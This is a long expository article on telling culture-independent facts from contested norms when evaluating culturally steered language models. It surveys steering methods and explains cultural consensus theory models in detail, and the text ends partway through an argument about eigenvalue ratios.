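# Telling shared knowledge from contested norms when evaluating culturally steered language models

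## What is cultural steering, and what kinds of question does it act on?

Cultural steering means getting a language model to answer in a way that fits a named culture. The term covers prompts, the choice of language, further training and direct changes to the numbers inside the model. Steering is useful to companies that offer one model worldwide because, without it, a model tends to answer as if the user lived in an English-speaking country. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models creative-writing prompts that mentioned no country, then compared the internal activity behind each response with typical patterns for 22 countries. The closest match was the United States for 33.1% of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%.

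A user in Jakarta may therefore get advice about a birthday party that would suit Chicago, and steering should fix that. If the same user asks what causes a haemorrhage, their location should not affect the answer. A well-steered model changes only some answers, so anyone who evaluates it has to know which ones should change. This is hard to judge because some facts differ from place to place and some widely held beliefs are wrong.

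### Ways of steering a model

The simplest way to steer a model toward a culture is to name a country in the prompt. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), an early study by Durmus and colleagues, did this with survey questions, and later researchers have used similar wording. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) ask the model how "someone from" a given country would answer. They also use a persona prompt, which tells the model that it is a citizen of that country filling in a survey. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more elaborate personas, which combine a country's average survey answers with a common local name.

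Asking in the local language can also steer a model, without naming any country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models the same questions in eight languages besides English. But language is an imprecise cue. Their survey data covered twelve Spanish-speaking countries, and a question in Spanish does not indicate whether the user is in Chile or Argentina. Researchers also disagree about whether language should count as a cue at all. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) treats it as a fault when a model's cultural answers shift with the language of the question.

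A third method bypasses the wording. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, run questions through the model with and without a phrase such as "in Greece" and average the difference in activations at one layer. That average is the steering vector, v. When the model answers a new question they replace the activations h at that layer with

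h′ = h + γv

where γ sets the strength. Too much strength can spoil the prose, and Khanuja and colleagues discarded settings that consistently did so. The recipe for v also matters. For its comparison method, *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) contrasts someone from the country who holds a typical value with someone who holds the opposite one. Two papers can thus both speak of a country's vector and mean rather different things by it.

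Fine-tuning is further training that alters the model's stored parameters, so the change persists in every later conversation. The training material may be survey answers, encyclopedia articles or short scenarios about local norms. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) compares these sources and warns that training on survey answers alone can make different cultures look alike and interfere with factual knowledge.

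Cultural cues can also reach a model when nobody intends to steer it. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) gives examples including a mention of poriyal, a dish that points to a Tamil context, the British word "flat", and the location of the user's IP address. These cues can conflict, as when someone writes "flat" from an American IP address.

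### Kinds of question

A *culture-independent question* has the same correct answer whoever asks it and wherever they live. Han and colleagues give the example of asking what percentage of the human body is water. The figure varies with age and build, but not with nationality or the language of the question. Examples from Dev and colleagues include the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit and the chemical symbol for gold.

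Their other example is the emergency telephone number. A model that gives "911" to a user in Athens has made a mistake, possibly a dangerous one. Han and colleagues classify this as "culturally-adaptive knowledge", together with food and customs. Unlike a custom, the number is a *locally varying fact*, which a Greek and an American have no reason to dispute. Once the question names the place ("What is the emergency number in Greece?"), it has one answer for everybody.

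Customs are looser. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia who hands the host a wrapped present. The host should set it aside and open it later; under the opposite norm, the host would open it on the spot. Arif and colleagues took such norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online collection of country profiles that can state each norm in a single line. They still treat the norms as preferences, because people within a country vary. People in a group agree on such a custom enough for a visitor to learn it, but another country may have the opposite custom.

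Other questions have no settled answer even within one country. Durmus and colleagues asked a model about policies that restrict headscarves in public places, which people in France and Turkey have argued about for decades. Adding "in Turkey" to that question does not determine an answer, because people there disagree, and a model that gives a single Turkish view has either taken a side or invented an average. According to Pothugunta and Lalor, Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how to handle dissent within a country. The following sections use *contested norm* to mean a question of how to act or what to value on which groups disagree with each other, as with presents, or members of one group disagree among themselves, as with headscarves.

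Groups also hold different beliefs about some questions of fact. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which has collected opinions in many countries since 1981, asked people where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. The correct answer is Washington DC. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) publishes the replies by country in its *World Values Survey* (2023) for Germany, *World Values Survey* (2024) for the Philippines and *World Values Survey* (2023) for China.

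| Country | Washington DC | London | Geneva | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17.5% | 15.6% | 43.4% | 23.0% |
| Philippines | 55.1% | 24.3% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| China | 36.4% | 25.0% | 27.9% | 8.2% |

These are raw counts of respondents, not estimates for whole populations, but the gap between Germany and the Philippines is large. The question is as culture-independent as the one about water, and Germans who say Geneva are wrong, even though the gap looks like a difference in custom.

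Questions should be sorted by whether the right answer depends on who is asking, or where, rather than by whether the topic is science or culture. Dev and colleagues show why sorting by topic fails. How people celebrate the Hindu festival of Holi is a cultural matter, but a user in Lima and a user in Delhi should get substantially the same account of it. The same applies to questions about the correct posture in Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance with fixed technical rules.

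Sorting facts from values does not work either. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,323 norms and labelled each as universal or specific to a culture. They label the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, a gesture that recalls Chinese funeral rites, as specific. They label the ban on torture as universal, and hold that a user's background gives a model no reason to soften it. If they are right, which is itself a moral question, then some evaluative questions are like the ones about water and gold, and their answers should not change with the user's culture.

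### Descriptive and evaluative questions

A descriptive question asks what people in a group do or believe, while an evaluative question asks what is right or best. "Do Indonesian hosts open presents at once?" is descriptive, and someone could answer it by observing enough parties. "Should a host open a present at once?" is evaluative. Observing what hosts do does not settle it, although the local habit may be most of the answer for a guest who only wants to be polite.

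Surveys are descriptive. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) likens World Values Survey data to the "Is" in the philosopher David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024), which probes models with questions from the same survey, calls its subject "descriptive ethics". If a model reproduces a country's answers, its output describes that country but doesn't show that the answers are good.

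A similar difference arises with plain facts. "What do people in country X believe causes this illness?" and "What causes this illness?" can have different correct answers. Suppose that many people in X blame cold air, but the real cause is a virus. "Cold air" is then the correct answer to the first question, and a health worker planning a vaccination campaign there needs to hear it. As an answer to the second question it is false, in X as everywhere else. The same model, under the same steering, has to report the local belief when asked the first question and avoid asserting it when asked the second.

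Steering prompts often blur this distinction. "How would someone from Germany answer: where is the IMF?" is a descriptive question, and "Geneva" is a defensible reply. With "I am from Germany. Where is the IMF?", the user wants the actual location. A persona prompt falls between the two, since a model playing a German respondent might reasonably make a typical German mistake. With steering vectors and fine-tuning, the user's prompt may not indicate which kind of answer is wanted. The intervention shifts the model towards Germany without specifying whether it should affect only the model's reports of what Germans think or also its own assertions.

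### Over-adaptation and under-adaptation

A steered model can therefore fail in two ways. *Over-adaptation* is changing an answer for a culture when it should stay the same: a German user asks where the IMF is and is told Geneva. *Under-adaptation* is failing to change an answer that should differ, such as giving 911 as the emergency number in Athens. Liang and colleagues use related terms for norms. "Scope deflation" is treating a universal norm as a local one, and "scope inflation" is treating a local norm as binding on everybody. They add a third error, attributing a norm to the wrong community, which can happen even when a model correctly varies its answer by culture.

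A model can avoid over-adapting by ignoring every cultural cue, or avoid under-adapting by changing all its answers at every cue. A useful evaluation must therefore detect both errors, but the most common kind detects only one.

That kind puts survey questions to a model and measures how close its answers come to those of a country's people. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) follows several earlier studies in this procedure while examining how far anyone can trust it. Liu and colleagues have the model state what percentage of people would choose each option, and they score each question as

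score = 1 − W / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance. To find W, imagine turning the model's percentages into the country's by moving answers along the scale, and add up the share moved times the number of steps. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The researchers average over all questions. They too speak of "over-aligning" with a country, but they mean that a model fits that country's opinions better than the worldwide average of human answers does, which is a separate matter from over-adaptation.

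This score misses over-adaptation partly because of the questions chosen. Liu and colleagues kept 144 of the survey's 259 questions, all matters of opinion, and removed those that call for objective answers or personal experience. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) likewise draws all 44 of its test questions per culture from the survey's section on social values, norms and stereotypes. These choices are sensible for studying opinions, but a test without culture-independent questions cannot detect when a model changes an answer that should stay the same across cultures.

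Putting the factual questions back would make things worse, because the measure takes a country's answers as the standard and so counts a shared mistake as correct. For example, we can apply the formula to the German replies about where the IMF is based, leaving out people who gave no city and keeping the cities in the survey's order. A model that puts all its weight on Washington scores 0.33, one that puts it all on Geneva scores 0.67, and one that reproduces the German spread of answers scores 1. (Cities have no natural order, but Geneva scores higher than Washington in any order.) With the Philippine replies, Washington scores 0.73 and Geneva 0.27. A model that answered Geneva for Germans and Washington for Filipinos would therefore outscore one that gave both the correct answer, Washington.

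*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey matching altogether as a test of cultural alignment. That seems too strong if the aim is to learn whether a model can describe a population's opinions. However, a high score is not evidence that the steering did no harm elsewhere.

Han and colleagues avoid this by testing on two separate sets of questions, one where answers should agree across languages and one where they should differ. But someone has to sort the questions first. Liang and colleagues had three annotators review each norm and kept it only if at least two confirmed the proposed label, which eliminated nearly a quarter of the 4,345 candidates. This sorting is slow and depends on the annotators' own view of what is universal.

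Consensus models, which anthropologists use to infer a group's accepted answers from the pattern of agreement among its members, might help separate questions whose answers should change with culture from those whose answers should not. They don't require an answer key. We would expect people everywhere to agree about the chemical symbol for gold, Indonesians to agree among themselves about presents, and the French to keep disagreeing about headscarves. If each kind of question produced a different pattern of agreement, we could use the replies to sort the questions. The IMF question illustrates a risk in this approach, because a common mistake there looks much like a local custom.

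## How does a consensus model find answers without an answer key?

An anthropologist in an unfamiliar place has no answer key for the questions they ask. The researcher Boster, for example, led Aguaruna people in Peru through gardens and asked what kind of manioc, a root crop, each plant was. They often disagreed, but the people who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked them again. He took this as a sign that they knew more.

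*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) describes Boster's study and builds a statistical model on the same idea, that people who know a subject agree on the answers more than people who don't. For example, tennis players should agree about the rules of tennis more than non-players do. According to Bernard's *Cultural consensus analysis*, much later research has found this pattern.

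Their model was the first in a family now called cultural consensus theory (CCT). It uses only a table of replies to estimate two things. The first is the *answer key*, the list of answers the group treats as correct. The second is each respondent's *competence* (D), the probability that the person knows the group's answer to a question. Competence measures fit with the group, so it measures factual knowledge only where the group has the facts right.

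### What the model assumes

The first assumption, *common truth*, is that a single answer key applies to everyone in the sample. This rules out a sample that mixes two groups with different keys, such as Indonesian and American hosts answering questions about when to open presents. (Later models allow for several keys.) It also rules out matters of personal taste, where each respondent has their own answer.

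*Local independence* means that, once we know the correct answer to a question, knowing one person's reply doesn't help us predict another's. Two people may agree because both know the answer, or because a guess happened to match. Respondents break this assumption if they confer, or if they learned the same mistake from the same film or schoolbook. Anyone with the answer key can test for this. If the assumption holds, respondents' raw answers should correlate, but their records of right and wrong answers should hardly correlate.

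Under *equal difficulty*, each person has the same competence on every question. That excludes a questionnaire that mixes easy questions with ones only specialists can answer, or one that covers several subjects, since someone who knows a lot about sailing may know little about tennis. Romney and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but in their simulations even fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm. In *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, Batchelder and Romney (1988) later proposed a version without it, in which each question has an easiness e that multiplies the odds that a person knows the answer. Someone with a competence of .5, or even odds, would have two-to-one odds of knowing the answer to a question with e = 2.

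The mathematics depends on two more conditions. People who don't know an answer must choose among the options at random, without leaning towards "true" or the first option on the list. Competence also can't fall below zero, so a respondent can be ignorant but not reliably wrong. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when respondents "know" incorrect answers.

### From matching answers to competence

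Suppose each question has L possible answers, one of which is correct. A respondent knows it with probability D. Otherwise they guess, and one guess in L succeeds. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

P(correct) = D + (1 − D)/L

On a test with five options per question, a person with a competence of .7 should get 76% right, with 70% from knowledge and 6% from lucky guesses. A teacher who knows the share of questions a student got right, T, can calculate the student's competence as D = (LT − 1)/(L − 1), where L is the number of options per question. This is the usual correction for guessing on aptitude tests. An anthropologist has no answer key, so they can't calculate T.

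But an anthropologist can count how often two people give the same answer. If their competences are D₁ and D₂, a match can come about in four ways:

- Both know the answer: D₁D₂
- The first knows it and the second guesses it: D₁(1 − D₂)/L
- The second knows it and the first guesses it: D₂(1 − D₁)/L
- Neither knows it and both guess the same option: (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)/L

Only in the last case can the two people agree on a wrong answer. The model therefore treats every shared error as a coincidence between guessers. When we add up the four terms, most of them cancel, leaving

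P(match) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

This is the formula for a correct answer with the product D₁D₂ in place of D, so the same correction for guessing works. If M is the share of questions on which the two people match, then

M* = (LM − 1)/(L − 1)

is an estimate of D₁D₂. More options make this estimate steadier, because guessers then match by accident less often. Romney and colleagues found that it took about five true-false questions to equal the reliability of one fill-in-the-blank question.

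Two students who give the same answer to 34 of 40 true-false questions have M = .85 and M* = .70. These values aren't enough to determine their competences, which might be .84 each, or .70 and 1. Adding a third person resolves the ambiguity. For example, if three people's corrected matches are .72 for the first and second, .63 for the first and third, and .56 for the second and third, then the square of the first person's competence is .72 × .63 / .56 = .81. The first person's D is therefore .9, and the second and third people's are .8 and .7.

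With more people there are more equations than unknowns, since 41 respondents form 820 pairs. Real replies also contain luck, so no set of competences will fit all the pairs exactly. Romney and colleagues choose the set that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the products and the observed M* values. They do this with factor analysis, which explains a table of correlations by a few underlying quantities called factors. Here the table has a row and a column for each respondent, and one factor should be enough because, apart from luck, each entry is the product of two respondents' competences. The procedure ignores the diagonal, where each person is compared with themselves.

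In one group of four students, the best-fitting competences were .90, .76, .36 and .12. Multiplying the competences of the two strongest students gives .68, close to their observed M* of .70. For the two weakest, the product is .04 and the observed value was .10.

This fit can produce estimates below 0 or above 1, which are impossible for a probability. In *Consensus Analysis*, the notes to the free software package AnthroTools, Jamieson-Lane and Purzycki (2025) explain that their program forces these values back into the range, but that the theoretical effect of doing so is unclear.

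People who tick "true" whenever they are unsure cause a different problem, because their answers match even when neither person knows the answer. For true-false questions, Batchelder and Romney avoid this by measuring agreement with the covariance, which is how much two people's answers vary together. Its expected value is π(1 − π)D₁D₂, where π is the share of questions whose correct answer is "true". This holds however strongly either person leans towards one option. The researcher then needs a value for π, which the matching method doesn't require.

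### From competence to the answer key

The second stage uses the competences to work out the answers. Romney and colleagues illustrate it with two people answering one true-false question. Their competences are .8 and .2, so by the first formula they answer correctly with probabilities .9 and .6. Before seeing their answers, we treat "true" and "false" as equally likely.

Suppose both people say "true". If the correct answer is "true", both are right, and the chance of that is .9 × .6 = .54. If it is "false", both are wrong, which has a chance of .1 × .4 = .04. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

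P("true" | both say "true") = .54 / (.54 + .04) = .931

If the weaker respondent says "false" instead, the two chances are .36 and .06, and the probability of "true" drops to .857. The stronger respondent's answer alone would give .9, so the weaker respondent's answer changes the probability only slightly in either direction.

For a larger group, local independence allows us to multiply the chances across all respondents. With true-false questions the calculation reduces to a weighted vote, in which each person's vote has the weight

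ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)]

The fraction inside the brackets is the person's odds of being right. Someone with zero competence gets no weight. A competence of .2 gets a weight of 0.41 and a competence of .8 gets 2.20, so one person at .8 outvotes five people at .2. Batchelder and Romney observe that a knowledgeable minority can therefore overrule the majority when the sample is small and people differ in competence. In large samples, the weighted vote and a simple majority usually produce the same answer key.

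The pattern of agreement among respondents fits an answer key and its reverse equally well. If every "true" in the key becomes "false" and vice versa, and every respondent is assumed to be as reliably wrong as they were previously right, the model predicts exactly the same replies. Batchelder and Romney prove this for a more general form of the model, and suggest choosing whichever key makes most respondents better than chance. The 1986 model builds in that choice by ruling out negative competence. This choice is sensible for most topics, but it doesn't come from the data.

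### Testing the model on questions with known answers

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they already knew. They took 40 general-knowledge questions of medium difficulty from a published set, turned them into true-false statements, and gave them to 41 students in the student union at the University of California, Irvine. The statements included "The capital of Hungary is Budapest" and "The spleen is the organ that produces insulin".

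They first estimated each student's competence from the matches alone, then calculated it again from the student's actual score. The two sets of estimates correlated at .93. Average competence was .54 without the key and .49 with it. Two university examinations gave similar results, with correlations of .978 for 60 students taking a final in the history of psychology and .89 for 35 students taking a midterm in the psychology of humour.

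The inferred answer key was correct on 39 of the 40 statements. The exception was "Burton is the last name of the movie actor who portrayed Spartacus". Kirk Douglas played Spartacus, but most of the students answered "true", and the model inferred the same answer.

Many students probably weren't guessing at random on this question. Richard Burton starred in several epics set in the ancient world, so his name would have seemed right. If all 41 students had the average competence of .54 and guessed at random when they didn't know, each would answer correctly with probability .77, and a majority would be wrong about a given statement less than once in 10,000 times. The model assumes that shared errors are coincidences, so when students made the same mistake, it counted their matching answers as knowledge. Romney and colleagues concede that "we can never guard against such errors completely",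 and suspect that this question is part of the reason the estimates without the key came out slightly too high.

Another statement in the test is that the Italian city destroyed by Vesuvius in 79 AD "was called Herculaneum". The eruption buried both Herculaneum and Pompeii, but the researchers marked the statement false, presumably because they expected Pompeii. The model also answered "false", so the study counts this as a success. Even on a test meant to cover plain facts, the model recovered what educated Americans would usually say.

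Romney and colleagues then picked just four of the students, two strong and two weak, and repeated the whole procedure.

| Student | Competence from the four students' matches | From all 41 students' matches | From the real key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .90 | .78 | .80 |
| 9 | .76 | .74 | .80 |
| 2 | .36 | .33 | .35 |
| 29 | .12 | .18 | .25 |

These four students' answers were enough for the model to classify 37 of the 40 statements correctly. All three errors came from the ten statements on which the students split two against two. The model assigned a probability of .823 to two of its wrong answers and .983 to the third, so a high probability does not guarantee a correct answer.

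The model also gives the number of respondents a study needs. Classifying 95% of true-false questions with 99% confidence takes 23 people if their average competence is .5, nine if it is .7 and four if it is .9. Test designers usually want hundreds, but the model needs far fewer because its assumptions are so strict. Batchelder and Romney point out that these numbers are slightly too low, since the calculation treats the competences as known. Meeting them also doesn't prevent the Spartacus problem. The 41 students were more than the calculation requires at their level of competence, and adding respondents with the same false belief would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

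The method works well when its assumptions hold. Batchelder and Romney simulated groups of ten respondents answering 50 questions, with competences between .5 and .9. The average competence estimates were within .02 of the true values in every combination they tried, and the estimates varied from run to run about as little as they would have if the researchers had scored the tests with the answer key. These results show that the calculation is sound, but not that real people meet the assumptions, because the simulated respondents were generated to meet them.

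### The informal version for rating scales

Counting matches suits questions with separate options, but many survey questions use a scale, such as rating from 1 to 10 how often divorce is justifiable. Respondents who choose 7 and 8 nearly agree, yet a count of matches treats them the same as respondents who choose 1 and 10. For ratings, researchers therefore use an *informal version* of the model, which keeps the overall procedure but does not model whether respondents know or guess the answers. Pothugunta and Lalor use this version to compare language models with respondents to the World Values Survey.

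It begins with the correlation between each pair of respondents across all the questions. Gatewood (2014), in *Consensus Analysis's Undiscussed Sampling Issue*, explains why this can replace the corrected matches. If two people are related only through a shared key, the correlation between them equals the product of their separate correlations with that key:

r₁₂ = r₁ₖ × r₂ₖ

where k stands for the key. This is the same structure as D₁D₂, so a single factor should again account for the table, and each person's number on that factor serves as their competence. An average correlation of .25 between respondents corresponds to an average competence of about .5. In the 41-student test the average correlation was .30, which is very nearly the square of .54.

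The group's answer to a question is then the average of the ratings, weighted by competence. Suppose three people with competences of .9, .6 and .3 give ratings of 8, 7 and 2. The weighted average is 6.7, compared with 5.7 if everyone counts equally. Pothugunta and Lalor round the result to the nearest point on the scale and describe this as a heuristic rather than a formal model of how people use rating scales.

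In the informal version, competence is no longer the probability of knowing an answer, and items in the key no longer have posterior probabilities. Correlation also ignores overall level. If one respondent rates everything exactly two points higher than another, their correlation is perfect, although they never choose the same number. Averaging can also produce a consensus answer that describes no one, such as 5 or 6 when half of a group answers 1 and the other half answers 10.

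Pothugunta and Lalor scale competence by dividing each respondent's raw number on the first factor by the 99th percentile in the group, because the raw numbers shrink as the sample grows. The best-fitting members of any group therefore score about 1, even when the group has little consensus. Their formula also removes minus signs, which in the original model indicate that a respondent's answers run against the group's. As a result, someone who systematically gives the opposite answers can receive a high competence score and a large weight in the answer key.

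### What the eigenvalue rule is meant to show

The consensus model depends on there being a single answer key. The usual check is to compare the factors' eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern of agreement each factor accounts for. In the 41-student test, the first five eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. The first is about five times the second, and the others decline slowly, as we would expect from random noise.

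If half the students had instead answered from a different key, members of each half would have matched each other more often than any single set of competences could explain, and this extra agreement would have produced a large second factor. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, the *eigenvalue ratio*, is therefore supposed to show whether respondents share one answer key. Romney and colleagues also expect every respondent to have a positive value on the first factor. Some of their own field data from Guatemala failed both tests.

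The 1986 paper gives no cut-off and requires only that the first factor be "several times" as large as the next. A ratio of 3 to 1 later became the usual rule of thumb. Gatewood uses 4 to 1, together with an average competence of at least .5 and few negative values.

There are good reasons to distrust any fixed number. Jamieson-Lane and Purzycki, whose AnthroTools package Pothugunta and Lalor used, report that simulated data rarely reach a ratio of 3 to 1 even when they satisfy every assumption of the model. They also note that the fitting procedure produces factor sizes that resemble eigenvalues but aren't identical to them.

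Gatewood's simulations suggest why genuine consensus can fail the eigenvalue ratio test. He generated replies from 30 imaginary respondents who each had an even chance of knowing any answer, then analysed the first 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 questions. The ratio rose almost linearly as he added questions, although the respondents' knowledge never changed. With only a few questions, guessers can agree by chance in ways that look like a faction, which inflates the second factor. These coincidences average out over more questions. The estimate of average competence stayed close to the true value however many questions he used. Gatewood recommends reporting average competence first and using about 30 questions.

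Ratios from questionnaires of different lengths therefore aren't directly comparable, and a long questionnaire makes a high ratio easier to reach. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* applies the 3-to-1 rule to panels of four personas, all played by the same language model, that judged 310 moral dilemmas. The panels for all 20 countries passed, with a median ratio of 22 or 23 depending on the model. This result is unsurprising with so many questions and personas that agreed about 95% of the time. It also doesn't show that the personas share a culture, because respondents that run on one model are not independent and may agree for that reason alone.

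Batchelder and Romney call the eigenvalue check only a "mild" test of fit. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016) propose a more direct test in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*. It uses the estimated key and competences to predict each person's replies and measures how much better the predictions are than guessing. Oravecz, Vandekerckhove and Batchelder argue that full Bayesian estimation should be the default way to fit these models. Jamieson-Lane and Purzycki agree that such methods need fewer assumptions and approximations than their own package, though the methods take much longer to run.

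The eigenvalue ratio describes a whole questionnaire, which is the more serious limitation for anyone trying to separate culture-independent questions from contested norms. The general-knowledge test passed comfortably with the Spartacus question in it. Romney and colleagues advise against putting much faith in the inferred answer to any particular question, because they could not prove that it belonged with the others or was equally difficult. An evaluator who put questions about gold, birthday presents and headscarves into one questionnaire would get a single ratio for all three. To get separate ratios, the evaluator would have to group the questions before running the model, which means doing some of the sorting by hand.

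## How can a consensus model tell that groups hold different answers?

The 1986 paper that introduced the consensus model includes a case in which the model failed. Weller, a co-author, had asked women in a Guatemalan town whether each of 27 diseases was contagious and whether it needed a "hot" or a "cold" medicine, a distinction from traditional medicine. Romney and colleagues analysed the two sets of replies separately.

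| | Contagious or not | Hot or cold medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation for the first four factors | .69, .08, .05, .03 | .23, .20, .10, .10 |
| Average correlation between respondents | .69 | .13 |
| Respondents with a negative value on the first factor | 0 of 24 | 11 of 23 |

The replies about contagion fit a single answer key very well. Average competence was .82, and the model classified every disease with a probability above .9999. All 24 women said measles was contagious and arthritis was not. The hot-cold replies failed every check. On measles, for example, the women split 13 to 10.

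A failed test doesn't show whether each woman had her own opinion or the women formed two groups, each with its own answer key. Romney and colleagues looked for a group by repeating the analysis on the 12 women with positive values, but they again found two factors of similar size (.24 and .22). They concluded that the women had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, reanalysed the same data and found one group for contagion and two for medicines. Their program first assigns people to groups at random. It then works out each group's most likely answers, moves each person to the group that fits them best, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers run it with one group, then two, and so on, and choose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards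 a close fit and penalises extra groups.

The two groups gave similar answers for 13 diseases, including flu and malaria, and different answers for the other 14, including measles and diabetes. Among those 14, one group tended to choose hot medicines for contagious diseases (a correlation of .79) and the other tended to do the opposite (−.85). Mueller and Veinott had picked out these diseases because the groups disagreed on them, so the opposite signs are expected. But the strength of the correlations suggests that each group was following a rule.

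The finding that there were two groups is tentative because the study included so few women, and because the subset that Romney and colleagues tried had no single answer key either. If the finding is right, women who seemed to share no beliefs about medicines did agree about half of the diseases.

### Models with several answer keys

Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, build groups into the consensus model itself. Each respondent belongs to one group and each group has its own answer key, but the researcher doesn't know in advance who belongs where. The model is for answers on a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100%. It converts each answer x to log-odds, ln[x/(1 − x)], so that the scale no longer has fixed ends. On this new scale, a person's answer is

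answer = a(T + error) + b

where T is the answer in their group's key. The typical size of the error is E × λ. E is the person's own imprecision, so a low E here corresponds to high competence, and λ is the difficulty of the question for that group.

The values a and b describe how the person uses the scale. Suppose the group's answer is 73%, which is 1 in log-odds. Someone with a = 1 and b = 0.5 will give 82% even if they make no error, and will lean towards high numbers on every other question too. Without a and b, the model might put people who tend to give high numbers into a separate group.

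If the model is right, the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three numbers:

r₁₂ = r₁ × r₂ × ρ

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two people's correlations with their own groups' keys, and ρ is the correlation between those keys. If both people belong to the same group, ρ = 1 and the formula reduces to the one for a single key. If they belong to different groups, ρ is lower, so they agree less with each other than with members of their own group, and one factor can no longer account for all the correlations.

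The researcher must set the number of groups before fitting the model. Anders and colleagues therefore fit it several times with different numbers and use a *posterior predictive check*, which tests whether data simulated from a fitted model resemble the real data. They simulate 500 sets of replies from each fitted model, calculate the eigenvalues, and plot them against those from the real replies. They choose the smallest number of groups that reproduces the pattern in the real eigenvalues.

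One test used 60 simulated respondents in three groups. The one-group version of the model reproduced only the first large eigenvalue, and the two-group version only the first two. The three-group version reproduced all three and put every respondent in the right group. The four-group version left its fourth group empty.

A second check tests whether some questions are harder than others. It measures how much the spread of people's answers varies from question to question. If the spread varies more than the fitted model predicts, the researcher should let λ differ between questions.

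The number of groups was harder to choose with real data. Anders and colleagues asked 66 people online how important 30 habits are for good health. A model with one group could not reproduce the eigenvalues. The two-group models did better, but each had trouble with one of the checks, so the researchers settled on three groups, with 39, 14 and 13 members. The largest group gave little weight to avoiding genetically modified food or periodically "detoxifying" the body, while both smaller groups thought these habits were much more important. The three groups' answer keys were still fairly similar, with correlations between .56 and .68. The evidence for a third group is weak, because the third factor was not much larger than the ones after it, and researchers judge the eigenvalue check by eye.

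*Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) adapts this approach to ordered ratings, which many opinion surveys use. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* (Anders, Alario and Batchelder) introduces CCTpack, a software package that also handles true-false questions. *A Formal Method for Detecting and Describing Cultural Complexity* (Lacy, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2018) offers approximations that are easier to carry out. *When there is more than one answer key* (Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, 2008) reports fieldwork in Bangladesh in which anthropologists found several answer keys for beliefs about bleeding after childbirth.

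### Predicting a group's answers to new questions

In all these models, the answer key is just a list. A group's answer to one question can't be used to predict its answer to the next, so researchers have to ask about everything. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, remove this restriction with infinite deep latent construct cultural consensus theory (iDLC-CCT).

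The model represents each item, such as a food or a joke, by an *embedding*. This is a list of numbers produced by a neural network, and similar items have similar lists. Each group has a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding. To get the group's answer, the model multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

T = φ₁ω₁ + φ₂ω₂ + φ₃ω₃ + …

where φ is the embedding and ω the weights. If a group rates apples and pears as healthy, the weights that fit those ratings will probably give plums a high rating too, even if nobody was asked about plums.

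iDLC-CCT also estimates the number of groups instead of requiring the researcher to set it. It does so with a Dirichlet process, a statistical device that allows for any number of groups and creates as many as the data seem to need.

Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 sets of ratings. In one, 210 people judged how effective 293 individuals were as leaders. Others covered the funniness of jokes, the healthiness of foods, the riskiness of technologies and activities, and first impressions of computer-generated faces. They fitted the model to about 80% of the items in most sets and tested its predictions on the rest. A version with one key explained an average of 33% of the variation (R² = .33). Allowing several keys raised this to 41% and improved the predictions in 32 of the 40 sets.

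The model found more than one group in every set, with an average of 4.82, but the number of groups can overstate how much people's keys differ. For judgements of a face's age, it found two groups, though nearly everyone was in the same one. It divided people who rated jokes into 12 groups, and this explained no more of the variation than a single key did.

The number of groups the model finds also depends on how it treats people's use of the rating scale. When Gürkan and Suchow gave everyone the same value of a in the leadership data, all the groups merged into one. The model also assigns each person to only one group, although they acknowledge that people may follow different norms in different settings.

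These results have two limitations for evaluators of cultural steering. Gürkan and Suchow left out domains they considered fully objective, so they did not test whether their model finds a single answer key for questions like the chemical symbol for gold. Also, the embeddings for the jokes came from RoBERTa, a language model. An evaluator who predicts human answers from one language model's embeddings and uses those predictions to grade another model may carry the first model's cultural assumptions into the grading standard.

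### What the eigenvalue ratio misses

The eigenvalue ratio, the simpler test for a single answer key, can indicate one key even when two groups disagree about many questions. We can calculate how many from the one-key model's matching formula. This is a deduction from the model, not a published finding.

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a long list of true-false questions. Everyone has the same competence, D, and we ignore sampling noise. The groups have the same answer key except on a fraction q of the questions, where their keys give opposite answers.

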